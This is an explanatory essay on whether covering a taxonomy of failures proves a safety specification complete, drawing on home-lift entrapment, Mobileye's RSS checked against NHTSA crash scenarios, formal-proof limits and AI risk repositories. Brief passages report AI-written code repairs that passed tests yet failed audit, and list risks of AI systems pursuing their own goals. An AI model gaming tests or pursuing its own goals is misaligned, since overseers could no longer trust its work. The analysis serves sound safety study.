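# Taxonomy coverage as evidence that a safety specification is complete

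## What does it mean to say that a safety specification covers a list of failures?

Before engineers build something that can hurt people, they usually write a safety specification, which states what it must and must not do to count as safe. The specification may be a few pages of rules for a lift or a set of formulas for a self-driving car. To show that nothing important is missing, developers often take a catalogue of known failures and point to the part of the specification that deals with each one. The specification's coverage of the catalogue is the share of failures for which they can do this.

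People mean several different things when they say a specification "deals with" a failure, so a developer's report of full coverage may suggest that the specification is complete when it isn't.

### The terms, in one home lift

A lift in a private house has a landing door at each floor and a second door or gate on the car, with a gap between the two. Ann Marie Buerkle, then acting chairman of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), wrote in a letter that if a child is in that gap when someone on another floor calls the lift, the car can drag the child into the shaft and crush the child against the sill of the next floor.

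The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual of hazard analysis, defines a loss as any outcome that the people with a stake in a system find unacceptable, in this case a child's death. It defines a hazard as a state of the system that leads to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. The hazard in the lift is a gap that can hold a child while the car is free to move. Nobody is hurt until a child steps into the gap and somebody presses a button. The handbook separates hazards from losses because designers control the lift but not the child, so the hazard is the part they can remove. It derives rules by negating hazards, so the hazard of a gap that can hold a child becomes the rule that no gap may be that wide.

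A failure scenario is a course of events like the one in Buerkle's letter, from the child in the gap to the sill of the next floor. A taxonomy is a set of named categories for sorting such scenarios or the hazards behind them, such as "trapped between the doors" and "fall into the shaft". A specification is complete if it includes every requirement needed to prevent the losses in question. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the lift is safe enough for a family home. A coverage claim is often part of that evidence.

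### Four meanings of "covered"

Someone who says that a lift specification covers entrapment may mean that the catalogue has a category for it, that the specification has a rule for it, that the rule is right, or that the lifts in people's houses follow the rule. Each of the first three can be true even if the next is not.

A missing rule is easy to overlook because one category can hold very different scenarios. Buerkle's letter lists nine incidents known to the commission's staff, including five deaths between the doors and a sixth in which a toddler was trapped beneath the lift. The catalogue entry "child crushed by the moving car" covers all six deaths, but if the specification's only rule for that entry limits the door gap, it does not address the sixth. Categories and rules don't always match one to one in more formal work either. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) describes how engineers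 turned a hazard analysis of a robot that helps people dress into formal rules. Three of the rules appeared under more than one category, and a single hazard could lead to requirements in several categories, each needing a different rule. A count of categories therefore gives only a rough idea of which rules exist.

The American lift code shows how a rule can exist and be wrong. According to Elevator World's *Solutions Needed to Ensure Children’s Safety*, the first edition, in 1921, limited the depth of the landing sill on passenger lifts to four inches. In 1981 the code's authors raised the limit for the gap in home lifts from four inches to five, and five it stayed until May 2017. Yet safety experts agree that a child can get stuck in a gap of more than four inches, as the commissioner Kaye (2019), in *Statement Of Commissioner Elliot F. Kaye on the Deadly Hazard*, pointed out. For some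 36 years, then, an auditor could have found the hazard in the catalogue, found a rule for it in the code, and ticked the entry. A lift that obeyed the rule could still kill. (Staff at CPSC found no home-lift incidents in their database from before 1981, though the early records may simply be thin.)

Even a correct rule does nothing if nobody follows it. CPSC (2021) sued the lift maker thyssenkrupp Access, alleging that builders and dealers had installed some of its lifts with a hazardous gap. A two-year-old had died in 2017, and two other children had been seriously injured. In case papers published by CPSC, the company attributed the excess space to improperly installed landing doors. It settled, and CPSC (2022) announced a recall of about 16,800 lifts for inspection. The commission's announcement of the suit did not allege a breach of the code, so the case does not prove that anyone broke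 a rule. It does show how a breach can happen when one firm makes the car and another hangs the door. An inch of error by the second firm can break a four-inch rule that the first firm followed.

These differences can greatly change a coverage figure. Suppose a catalogue has ten entries on home lifts. The specification mentions all ten and has rules for nine, eight of those rules are right, and the lift as installed follows seven of the eight. Its maker could truthfully report coverage of 100, 90, 80 or 70 per cent. Anyone can check the first two figures by comparing the documents. Checking the 80 requires knowing how small children fit into gaps, and checking the 70 requires measuring the installed lift.

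### Checking against the specification, and checking the specification

Checking a lift's measurements against the code is an example of what engineers call verification. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) describes verification as comparing the real system's behaviour with the specification. Validation establishes that the specification captures what the people who need the system want from it. In 2010, a home lift with a five-inch gap would have passed verification against the code. Only validation could have found the fault, by asking whether a child could fit into the gap.

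An invented case in *Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) shows why more verification does not help. A delivery robot swerves off an icy road to avoid a pile-up, expecting to brake on grass. The grass is covered in snow, and the robot slides towards children with a sledge. Nobody had listed snow as a kind of ground the robot must handle, so it could have passed tests against every requirement its makers had.

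Leveson and Thomas describe a similar real case. The landing legs of the Mars Polar Lander produced false sensor signals as they unfolded, which was expected, but the software requirements did not mention it. No component had broken, but the software registered a touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

Kroll and Berzins note that machine learning systems often have no explicit specification, and that the choice of training data and training objective stands in for one. They ask what such a system can be verified or validated against. A developer who then adopts a list of failures as the standard has something to check the system against, but has also used the list to define safety.

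### Complete with respect to what?

Validation is difficult because no final check can show that a specification is complete relative to the world. As Meyer (2019) explains in *Are my requirements complete?*, knowing that nothing is missing would require a fuller description of everything people want and everything the surroundings impose, and that description would have to be checked for completeness too. We can, however, at least partly check whether a specification is complete relative to something already written down.

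One checkable kind, called sufficient completeness, comes from a 1978 article by the computer scientists John Guttag and Jim Horning. Meyer illustrates it with a point on a line. One can create a point, move it by a whole number of steps, and ask for its position x. Two rules govern it:

x(new) = 0
x(move(p, m)) = x(p) + m

A simple specification for a point might have two rules. A new point is at zero, and moving a point by m steps adds m to its position. These rules determine where a point is after any series of moves, so the specification is sufficiently complete, meaning that its rules answer every properly formed question about the point. Without the second rule, the specification would not determine where a new point is after a move of three steps, and a reader could find that gap from the specification alone.

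For real requirements, Meyer recommends filling in, as far as possible, a table of how every command affects everything one can observe. For the lift, the rows would be commands such as "call" and "open", and the columns would be facts such as whether the car is moving and whether the landing door is locked. An empty cell is a visible gap, but if nobody thought to add a column for whether a child is between the doors, there is no empty cell to show that this fact is missing.

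Other work on requirements is limited in the same way. *Completeness, robustness, and safety in real-time software requirements specification* gives a rigorous test of whether requirements are "internally complete", meaning that they answer every question that can be raised from what the specification already contains. In *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems*, Leveson reports that a checklist for finding missing or faulty requirements grew from 26 criteria in the mid-1980s to more than 60. Trials on spacecraft systems had supported its usefulness, so a list can evidently be useful with fewer than half the criteria it will later contain.

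A specification is complete relative to a list of failures if it has a correct rule for every entry. It can still be incomplete relative to the world, and one reason is that new kinds of failure can appear after the list is written. Elevator World reports that the danger in home lifts used to come mainly from swinging landing doors and car gates, until folding car doors introduced another hazard. The code that took effect in 2017 therefore set rules for the stiffness of folding doors as well as for the gap between the landing door and the car door.

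Each entry also stands for many situations. Counting an entry as covered assumes that the system behaves the same way, or at least fails the same way, in all of them, which Alexander and colleagues call the uniformity hypothesis. For example, "Child between the doors" groups a two-year-old with a four-year-old, and a rigid door with one that bends when pushed. They argue that a coverage measure cannot convince anyone without some reason to think that the catalogue divides situations in the right places.

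### What a formal proof inherits

Much of the appeal of formal methods is that they avoid this grouping problem. A formal proof is a machine-checked mathematical demonstration that a program meets its specification on every input the specification allows, including those nobody tried. This is a large advantage over a finite list of tests. *SWE-Proof* (2026) examined AI-written repairs to real software and found that an audit overturned 26.8% of those that had passed every test. When the AI worked from a formal specification, almost every repair that passed the tests also survived the final check, with a loss of only 0.9 percentage points. However, that final check was a proof against a reference specification, which the researchers assumed was correct.

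In ordinary engineering, nobody supplies such a reference. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) gives the example of a function that is meant to add one to a number but subtracts one. If the specification requires only that the function take a whole number and return a whole number, the function is provably correct. Similarly, a lift with a five-inch gap complies with the 1981 code.

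Larger systems fail in the same way. *DafnyCert* (2026), a study of how to measure the strength of specifications, reports that an earlier tool found ten specification bugs in six formally verified systems. Each bug would have let a wrong program pass the proof. *DafnyCert* looks for such weaknesses by altering a program, keeping the altered versions that still pass, and running them to see what they do.

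*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a collection of security software, written mostly by AI agents, that met all of its nearly 50,000 proof obligations but still contained defects. In one case, an agent had swapped two fields in the formula for an encryption key. No property in the specification concerned the order of the fields, so the swap could not make a proof fail. The fault was discovered when the program tried to exchange encrypted messages with an independently written one.

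Proof does rule out failures within its scope. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes had an AI agent attack a file-compression program that other agents had written and proved correct. More than 105 million test runs found no memory faults in the program's own code, but they did find a crash in a part that had no specification and a memory fault in the underlying runtime, which every proof in the Lean language assumes to be sound.

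As AI makes proofs easier to produce, the specification becomes the weak point. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected the difficulty to move to the specification, and *The Prover Is the Judge* reports from experience that it did. The most ambitious proposals for AI safety face the same problem on a larger scale. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) would give AI systems a quantitative guarantee that they satisfy a safety specification, but the guarantee holds only relative to a mathematical model of the world. That model should include every future effect relevant to the specification, and deciding which effects are relevant again requires validation.

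### Who makes coverage claims, and why

Mobileye, a supplier of driving technology, checked its formal model of safe driving, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), against 37 types of road crash. Process plants write a safety requirements specification for the equipment that shuts a process down in an emergency. In *What was Said, What was not Said*, Jahanian (2025) advises engineers to tag each requirement so they can trace it through verification and validation. Jahanian also warns that a requirement missing from the specification will be missing from the design and the checks. In Jahanian's experience, the requirements most often missing concern what the system must not do.

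AI developers have adopted the practice, using their own taxonomies. *ATBench* (2026), a set of test cases for AI agents, sorts unsafe behaviour by 8 sources of risk, 14 modes of failure and 10 kinds of harm, and uses these categories to control what the test set covers. Outside AI, the starting list often comes from a regulator or a standards body. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that other industries derive their safety requirements from established obligations, which the most advanced AI still lacks. Developers therefore have more say over the list they measure themselves against.

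Checking a specification against a list of failures is practical because the list is finite, so the check comes to an end and an outsider can repeat it. *EN 81-71* (2022), a lift standard from the European standards body CEN, has a list of significant hazards followed by a chapter of safety requirements. An annex relates the standard to the legal requirements it is meant to cover. A regulator can compare the documents and look for gaps. Nobody can check a specification against every failure that could happen, so the list has to stand in for them. If a specification deals with every failure on a list, how much has its developer shown about failures that are not on it, and what would make the evidence stronger?

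## What did checking a driving-safety model against 37 crash scenarios show?

Mobileye's check of RSS is a good case for studying coverage claims because outsiders can repeat most of it. Mobileye published the model and its reasoning about many kinds of crash. The US government published the list of crash types, with figures for how often each happens and how much harm it does.

Mobileye wanted a formal model because it doubted that road tests could ever show a self-driving car to be safe enough. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the risk of a fatal accident with a human driver at about one in a million per hour, and aimed for a thousandth of that. A car would have to drive some 30 billion miles to demonstrate such a low risk, and any change to its planning software would mean driving them all again. They also distrusted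 tests built on lists of scenarios, because they thought a developer could tune a car to pass the listed ones without giving much reason to expect it to handle similar ones. They proposed instead to define careful driving mathematically and to prove that a car that obeys the definition never causes an accident.

### How RSS works

RSS starts from five rules that most drivers would recognise. A car must not run into the car ahead, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is limited, and it must avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another. Four definitions turn these rules into conditions a computer can check.

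A safe distance is a gap large enough to avoid a collision even if the other driver does something abrupt but foreseeable. RSS defines one safe distance along the lane and another sideways. A situation is dangerous when both gaps are too small at once. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes have no lengthwise gap, but they are not in danger as long as the sideways gap is wide enough. The proper response is what each driver must do once a situation becomes dangerous, such as braking at no less than a set rate. The party or parties that failed to make the proper response are responsible for the crash.

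For a car that follows another, the minimum safe distance d is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b) − v₂² / (2B)

Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, may accelerate at up to a in that time, and then brakes at b or more. The front car brakes at no more than B. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

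Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at a = 3 m/s² during its 0.5 s response time, then brakes at b = 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 m during the response time, reaches 21.5 m/s, and needs another 57.8 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m, so the gap must be 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m.

The proof that such a gap is enough covers the whole drive. While the gap is safe, the cars cannot be touching. If it becomes unsafe, the rear car begins its proper response. By the definition of the safe distance, that response ends without a collision, with either the gap safe again or the car stopped. A stopped car may not set off until the gap is safe, and the same argument then applies again.

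Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state that it holds only if the front car brakes no harder than B and does not roll backwards. A developer could avoid setting a limit on B by assuming that the front car might stop instantly. But that would raise the gap in the example to 68 m, and the car would have to treat all traffic ahead as stationary, which would be unworkable on a busy road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to choose a reasonable value. In an overview of its own driving standard, the engineering association IEEE (2022) notes that Germany has done so, allowing developers to assume that the car in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s². Using 10 instead of 8 makes the gap in the example 48 m.

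If the rear car brakes on a slick patch that halves its braking to 2 m/s², it needs about 116 m to stop instead of 58, and the safe gap grows to about 101 m. With only the 43 m gap that was safe on a dry road, it would hit the stationary car in front at about 15 m/s, or 55 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for different values on wet roads, ice and snow, so RSS can account for a slick patch that the car has detected. If the car has not detected it, the formula is still correct but uses the wrong braking value.

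### Where the 37 scenarios came from

The list Mobileye used treats the crash on the slick patch and the same crash on a dry road as one scenario, "lead vehicle decelerating", unless the rear car skids out of control. Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa (2007) compiled the list in *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* for the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, to help researchers decide which crashes to tackle first. They used national figures for 2004 from a database of police reports and included every crash involving at least one light vehicle, meaning a car, van, sports utility vehicle or small pickup. The figures cover vehicles driven by people and omit crashes that were not reported to the police.

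The new list drew on two older ones. General Motors had started with 100 short descriptions of crashes and merged similar ones until 44 remained. The US transport department had built its list from crash-database codes that record what a vehicle was doing before the crash and which event made the crash imminent. That list left out crashes involving more than two vehicles and some uncommon types, such as those involving vehicle failure. Najm and colleagues extended the coding approach to all crashes so that others could update the figures every year.

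The 37 scenarios mostly describe movements because the codes do. The General Motors list had a separate entry for a driver who brakes on a slick road and hits the car ahead. The newer list has no such entry, although it gives statistics on road surface and weather within each scenario. It also lacks the entry General Motors reserved for crashes that might not have happened without some new safety technology, an omission that matters more for a self-driving car than it did for the traffic of 2004.

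The list covers about 5.94 million crashes. Najm and colleagues estimated their harm at 2.77 million functional years lost, a measure of the years of life and ability that deaths and injuries take away. Common crashes are often not the worst. Running into a stopped car accounts for 16.4% of crashes but 8.7% of years lost, while loss of control without a prior manoeuvre or other action accounts for 8.9% of crashes and 17.3% of years lost.

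One of the 37 scenarios, "other", covers hit-and-runs, rollovers on the road, crashes with no driver present and reports too vague to classify, which together make up 0.6% of crashes. The remaining 36 scenarios account for 99.4%, but Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* attributes that figure to all 37. The figure is the share of reported crashes that analysts could place in a named scenario, and it does not depend on RSS.

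### What Mobileye worked through

Mobileye applied RSS to fourteen kinds of crash from the list. Four involve running into a car ahead, three involve cutting in or drifting in the same direction, two involve meeting oncoming traffic, and four concern right of way at junctions. The last is a collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. For each, the company worked out when the situation became dangerous, what the proper response was and who failed to make it.

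A single paragraph covers the four kinds of rear-end crash because they are all the same under RSS. The rear car is responsible because it did not make its proper response. If a car cuts in too closely and causes a crash, that car is responsible, though under RSS the other car should still brake moderately and try to get out of danger.

Matched to the US list, these headings account for 55% to 64% of crashes, depending on how one matches a heading about left turns and whether "vulnerable road user" includes animals, as it does in Mobileye's definition. On any of these matchings, they account for a little over half of the years lost. Other crashes between vehicles, such as reversing into another car or turning left at traffic lights, have no heading. RSS may well handle them, since its definitions are general, but Mobileye leaves the reader to work that out.

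The company concludes that RSS covers every scenario with more than one road user. It excludes the others, which it lists as vehicle failure, loss of control, crashes into stationary objects, "etc." It also leaves roads without clear lanes or structure to a later article, saying that RSS handles them but that there was no room to show how. The US tables do not sort crashes by this feature, so nobody can tell from them how many crashes happened on such roads, though crashes in the named exclusions are easier to add up.

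| Scenarios set aside | Share of crashes | Share of functional years lost |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle failure | 0.71% | 0.93% |
| Loss of control (two scenarios) | 10.63% | 19.03% |
| Crash into an object (two scenarios) | 1.43% | 0.78% |
| **Total that Mobileye names** | **12.77%** | **20.74%** |
| Leaving the road edge (three scenarios) | 7.87% | 11.19% |
| Incident without a collision | 0.77% | 0.45% |
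| **Total on a wider reading of "etc."** | **21.41%** | **32.38%** |

On the narrow reading, the exclusions make up about an eighth of crashes and a fifth of the harm. The wider reading is an inference, since Mobileye does not say what "etc." includes. The inference is strong for cars that leave the road, because nearly 99% of those crashes involved one vehicle. It is weaker for incidents without a collision, most of which involved two or more vehicles, but these incidents hardly change the total. If the "other" category is also removed, RSS could cover at most 86.6% of crashes on the narrow reading and 78.0% on the wider one, or 78.5% and 66.9% of years lost.

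Mobileye justifies the exclusions on the grounds that RSS deals only with situations that involve several road users. This is a fair limit for a model of how cars should behave towards each other, but the crash categories don't match it exactly. About 87,000 of the loss-of-control crashes, roughly one in seven, involved at least one other vehicle. The exclusion therefore removes crashes in which a car skids into oncoming traffic, as well as those in which a car spins into a ditch alone.

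The shares describe what human drivers did in 2004 and are not a forecast for self-driving cars. Speeding and inexperience contribute to many losses of control, and software may do better on both. It may also fail in ways that people do not. RSS assumes that a car's hardware and software work properly, and Mobileye treats perception (detecting other road users and measuring their position and speed) as a separate engineering problem. A car that fails to detect a lorry can crash into it even if the car's planning software follows every RSS rule.

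### What "covered" meant

Mobileye's stated goal was to show that when a driver's response is proper under RSS, a person judging the same situation would agree. It did not set out to show that a car running RSS would avoid all these crashes. In terms of the home lift example, Mobileye was trying to show that a rule is right, not only that one exists, but it judged rightness by whether RSS and people agree about blame.

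The difference is clearest when a child runs out from behind a parked car. Mobileye calculates that to always stop in time, a car would have to pass parked cars at less than 1 m/s, even from 5 m away. It rejects this as too defensive and asks instead when the car would be at fault.

Under RSS, the car is not responsible for hitting the child if it was driving at a reasonable speed, did not accelerate after the child came into view, and braked until it either stopped or hit the child. Its average speed between the child coming into view and the collision must also have been lower than the child's. Because both averages cover the same period, this means the car must have travelled less far than the child. If the child runs 2 m before the collision, a car that travelled 1.9 m in that time can hit the child without being responsible, but one that travelled 2.1 m is at fault.

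Mobileye argues that the rule keeps such collisions tolerable, because either the car will be moving much more slowly than the child, who is then to blame by common sense, or both will be moving slowly and the damage should be slight. Some rule of this kind is also unavoidable. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, and it can avoid ever being in that position only by staying parked. Still, someone who hears that RSS covers pedestrian crashes could easily believe that the car will not hit pedestrians. A covered scenario can still end in injury to a child, even if that is the loss to be prevented.

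RSS also matches human judgement less completely than the conclusion suggests. Suppose a car turns left across oncoming traffic while an approaching car still has room to stop, and the approaching driver fails to brake. Under RSS, the approaching driver can be solely responsible. Mobileye grants that people would often partly blame the turning car, but replies that RSS never clears the automated car where a person would blame it, since an automated car with priority will not insist on its right of way. That answer works if the automated car is the one approaching, but if it is the one turning, RSS may clear it where, by Mobileye's own account, people would often partly blame it.

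Mobileye reports no survey of drivers, judges or insurers, so the human verdicts in its comparison are its own. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a more cautious method. The researchers use three models to decide which car is responsible for a computer-generated crash, then compare and report all three results in case the verdict depends on which model is used. Their main reference is a model that brakes by degrees, which they consider closer to how drivers brake than a switch between safe and unsafe. RSS is one of the two auxiliary checks.

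The exercise was still useful. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS)*, a fact sheet from Intel, which had bought Mobileye, argues that because the model can be proved correct, testing is needed only to confirm that the implementation matches the specification. Such testing is verification, and it would not check whether the specification itself is right. Working through real kinds of crash made Mobileye spell out what RSS implies for a hidden child or a driver who turns across traffic, so readers can now disagree with Mobileye on specific points.

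### When the assumptions fail

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined the following-distance formula itself. Intel funded the research and employed Weast, so they were not wholly independent of the formula's developers. They confirmed the formula for common situations but found a kind of collision that it misses.

The formula compares where the two cars stop. If the rear car has much better brakes, its calculated stopping point can be behind the front car's even though the two would collide before then. If the brakes in the earlier example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the formula gives a negative number, which means that no gap is needed. But the rear car gains 0.9 m on the front car before it begins to brake, and a total of 2.4 m by the time their speeds match, so the cars collide if the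 initial gap is less than 2.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had assumed in their proof that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, but they did not include this condition when they stated the formula. Koopman and colleagues added a correction for the missing case.

Their larger concern was the numbers that go into the formula. Braking depends on the grip of each tyre, the slope of the road and how sharply the car is turning, because grip that a tyre uses for cornering is not available for stopping. RSS's coordinates leave out much of this. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal study of the model, explains that they measure a car's position along and across its lane and abstract away the geometry of the road. A car's own brakes may also be hot, wet or worn, and the car in front may have better brakes than its maker fitted. On the same stretch of road, the front car may brake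 on a cleared wheel track while the one behind, slightly to the side, is on ice.

Some events break the assumptions. A boulder can fall on the road and stop the front car faster than any brakes could. The front car can swerve away and reveal a much slower one close ahead. Koopman and colleagues also describe a steep valley with ice at the bottom. The front car slides down one side and up the other, then slides back and hits the car behind. That car had left a large gap but was also sliding towards the bottom, unable to stop.

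Always allowing for the worst conditions is impractical. For two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances from 1.4 m, with excellent brakes on the rear car and poor ones on the front car, to 727 m, with the rear car on ice and the front car on a good surface. A 700 m gap would be unacceptable on a dry summer's day. They propose instead to divide driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and to prove RSS safe within each. The car would then have to identify its current region, and could get it wrong. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that this does not remove the uncertainty, but they prefer to confine it to identifying the region, where engineers can estimate it, and to keep it out of the proofs.

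Their proposal also suggests a better way to build a catalogue for checking RSS. An example in the paper divides car-following into 42 combinations of front and rear braking ability, each with its own safe distance. The US list divides rear-end crashes mainly by whether the front car was stopped, slowing, speeding up or moving steadily, but Mobileye found that RSS treats all four alike. The list leaves out differences in braking ability, which changed the safe gap from 43 m to 101 m.

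An Intel employee co-wrote the critique, so it is partly the developers' own response to the problem. Intel's fact sheet likewise says that users can adjust the variables to the situation or country. Neither response gives a car a way to determine how slippery the next hundred metres will be. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, presents full safety proofs for automated driving as its ultimate goal and discusses what is still needed to reach it.

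### RSS and IEEE 2846 in 2025 and 2026

RSS remains part of Mobileye's plans. Mobileye's *MaaS and Robotaxis at Scale*, from June 2026, lists it as one of two key safety frameworks. The other is a system in which an independent layer of software monitors driving decisions. According to Mobileye's *AV Safety* blog, the testing company TÜV SÜD certified the firm's safety approach in May 2026 for cars that drive themselves within set conditions. *Mobileye to launch own robotaxi service in US from 2027* (Vimal, 2026) reports that the company intends to move from supplying technology to running its own taxis.

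Outside the company, a standard published in 2022, IEEE 2846, now addresses what a car may assume about other road users. It lists the assumptions that a safety model must at least consider in a set of common situations, for example that a car ahead will not brake harder than some maximum. It does not require RSS or any other particular model. The maximum has to reflect "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the standard defines as technically possible and occurring at a credible or measurable rate. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, published in April 2025, describes how developers can arrive at actual values.

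Intel initially had a leading role in the standard. Weast chaired the working group for more than two years, until he stepped down in 2022 and Francesca Favaro of Waymo replaced him, as IEEE reported that June. By May 2026, the group had eight active voting members, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber but not Intel or Mobileye, according to an IEEE status report (2026).

The claim made for the standard's scenarios is more modest than Mobileye's claim for the crash list. The 2022 overview describes seven initial scenarios, such as driving behind another road user or approaching a junction with a blocked view, and warns readers not to take them as "an exhaustive taxonomy". IEEE's working group also places perception and prediction errors outside the standard's scope, and states that the standard does not guarantee the overall system's safety in all scenarios. In May 2026 the group reported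 an amendment, IEEE 2846a, that adds scenarios and road users.

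## How are taxonomies of failure built, and what do they leave out?

The crash list that Mobileye used came from police reports, so it could include only crashes that had already happened and that an officer had recorded. Other lists have different gaps, depending on where their builders looked. AI is a good field for studying these gaps because so many people have listed its risks. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 74 of these lists, or "frameworks". They sorted the entries into 7 domains, such as "Privacy & security", and 24 narrower subdomains, and recorded which of these each framework mentions, so readers can compare lists built in different ways.

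### Four ways to build a list

The most direct way to build a taxonomy of failure is to collect failures and group them. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes two recent examples. Li and colleagues sorted 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI, and Stanley and Lettie sorted 135 involving chatbots. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) traces many general AI taxonomies to the need to label incidents like these.

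Every category in such a list is based on something that happened, but the method misses failures that have not happened yet or that nobody noticed or reported. Slattery and colleagues count 15 of the 24 subdomains in Li's list and 6 in the chatbot list. Neither list includes AI systems that pursue their own goals or harm from interactions between AI systems.

A builder can also choose a few dimensions and combine their values. In 2016 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy crossed two stages (before and after deployment) with four causes (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or by the AI system itself) to get eight paths to dangerous AI. A grid like this has cells for events that nobody has seen, but it leaves out any dimension that nobody thought of, just as Meyer's table of requirements was missing a column. A more recent scheme, by Chin, describes catastrophic risks by seven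 attributes, including intent and reach. It includes AI systems that pursue their own goals, but not discrimination, privacy or misinformation. Chin chose to cover only catastrophes, but a developer who adopted the scheme as a general list of risks would omit those other harms too.

Other builders copy categories from laws, standards and company policies. AIR 2024, for example, contains 314 types of risk from such documents (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026, *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*). An auditor can trace each category to an obligation, but a risk gets onto the list only after a legislature or company has recognised it and agreed on how to word it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that the major regulations predate the widespread use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

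The legal texts also change. Golpayegani and colleagues built their vocabulary from the EU's AI Act while politicians were still negotiating it, working through seven versions between April 2021 and July 2024. Amendments followed in July 2026. The European standards meant to fill in the details were late, so the researchers used international ones that seemed likely to be adopted.

Merging published lists can fill some of these gaps, but the merged list still lacks whatever all its sources lack. The sources also often draw on each other. Three of the 74 frameworks have the same lead author, Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind, and Slattery and colleagues used one of the three as the starting point for their own domains. A risk may therefore appear in many lists only because their builders read the same papers.

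### When does a builder stop?

Whichever method builders choose, they have to decide when the list is finished. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, looked at 73 papers that proposed taxonomies and found that 30 did not identify how the researchers had built them. They proposed a step-by-step method. Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021), in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*, found that 77% of the taxonomy-building papers they reviewed used this method, but only 48% of the papers were clear about the conditions for stopping.

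In this method, a taxonomy is a set of dimensions, each with two or more possible values, and every object has exactly one value on each dimension. The builder first decides what the taxonomy is for and what conditions it must meet before the work stops. In each round, the builder either examines some objects and looks for what distinguishes them, or thinks up a dimension and looks for objects that fit it. The rounds continue until the taxonomy meets the conditions.

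Nickerson and colleagues list eight objective conditions, which a builder may choose among or add to:

- The builder has examined every object or a representative sample.
- The last round added no dimensions or values.
- The last round merged or split no dimensions or values.
- The last round merged or split no objects.
- Every value has at least one object.
- No dimension repeats another.
- No value repeats another in the same dimension.
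- No combination of values repeats another.

The taxonomy must also be concise, comprehensive, easy to extend, detailed enough to tell objects apart, and useful for explaining something about them. The builder has to judge whether it meets these five requirements.

They demonstrated the method on mobile phone applications. They started with three applications and derived two dimensions, and after five rounds they had twelve applications and seven dimensions. In the sixth round they added three more applications: mobile auctions and financial services, distance education, and ticketing. They stopped there because all three fitted the existing dimensions.

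The fact that three applications needed no new dimension is weak evidence about unexamined applications. If one application in five needed a new dimension, three chosen at random would still all fit about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). These three were also not chosen at random, since all fifteen applications came from two articles published in 2002 and 2007.

The condition about a representative sample comes closest to testing a taxonomy against unseen objects, but a builder can sample only from objects that exist. The condition about empty values is worse for safety work, because the builder must either find an object that has each value or delete the value. This works for a taxonomy of phone applications, but the builder of a taxonomy of failures could end up deleting the category for a disaster that has not happened yet.

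Nickerson and colleagues aimed for useful taxonomies and did not offer these conditions as proof of completeness. Their seven dimensions allow 192 combinations, and they suggested filling one of the empty ones with an application that lets older people report on their health to a group of friends. Such a grid can help people find new combinations of known values, but it doesn't show what an eighth dimension might be.

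### How the MIT AI Risk Repository grew

The repository shows the same difficulty on a larger scale. In April 2024 Slattery and colleagues searched for papers that classify AI risks, and the full search produced 17,288 articles. Two people screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their choices and showed them the articles most likely to be relevant first. One of their conditions for stopping was finding 50 irrelevant articles in a row.

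They met that condition while a paper they already knew to be important was still several thousand places down the queue. They noticed only because another condition required them to find four known key papers. When they switched models, the missing paper appeared within the first two results. The long run with nothing new was partly a result of how the software ranked the articles.

The database search found only 21 of the 43 frameworks from this first phase, and the rest came from following citations and asking experts. All 31 later additions came from recommendations. The researchers left out work in languages other than English and lists limited to one industry or one kind of risk, so the repository is likely to miss risks that appear only in those sources.

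The researchers sorted the entries in two ways. The causal taxonomy, adapted from Yampolskiy's, records whether a person or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy classifies risks by the kind of hazard or harm. It began as Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 list of language model risks, which had six areas and 20 subcategories. The researchers changed the categories whenever entries did not fit.

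They had to add a domain for failures of AI systems themselves, including systems that pursue their own goals, are unreliable or are hard to interpret. They also added security weaknesses, competition between developers, governance failure and the welfare of AI systems. After three rounds, they considered the taxonomy "complete for the set of risks described" in their database.

| Version | Date | Frameworks |
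|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 56 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 65 |
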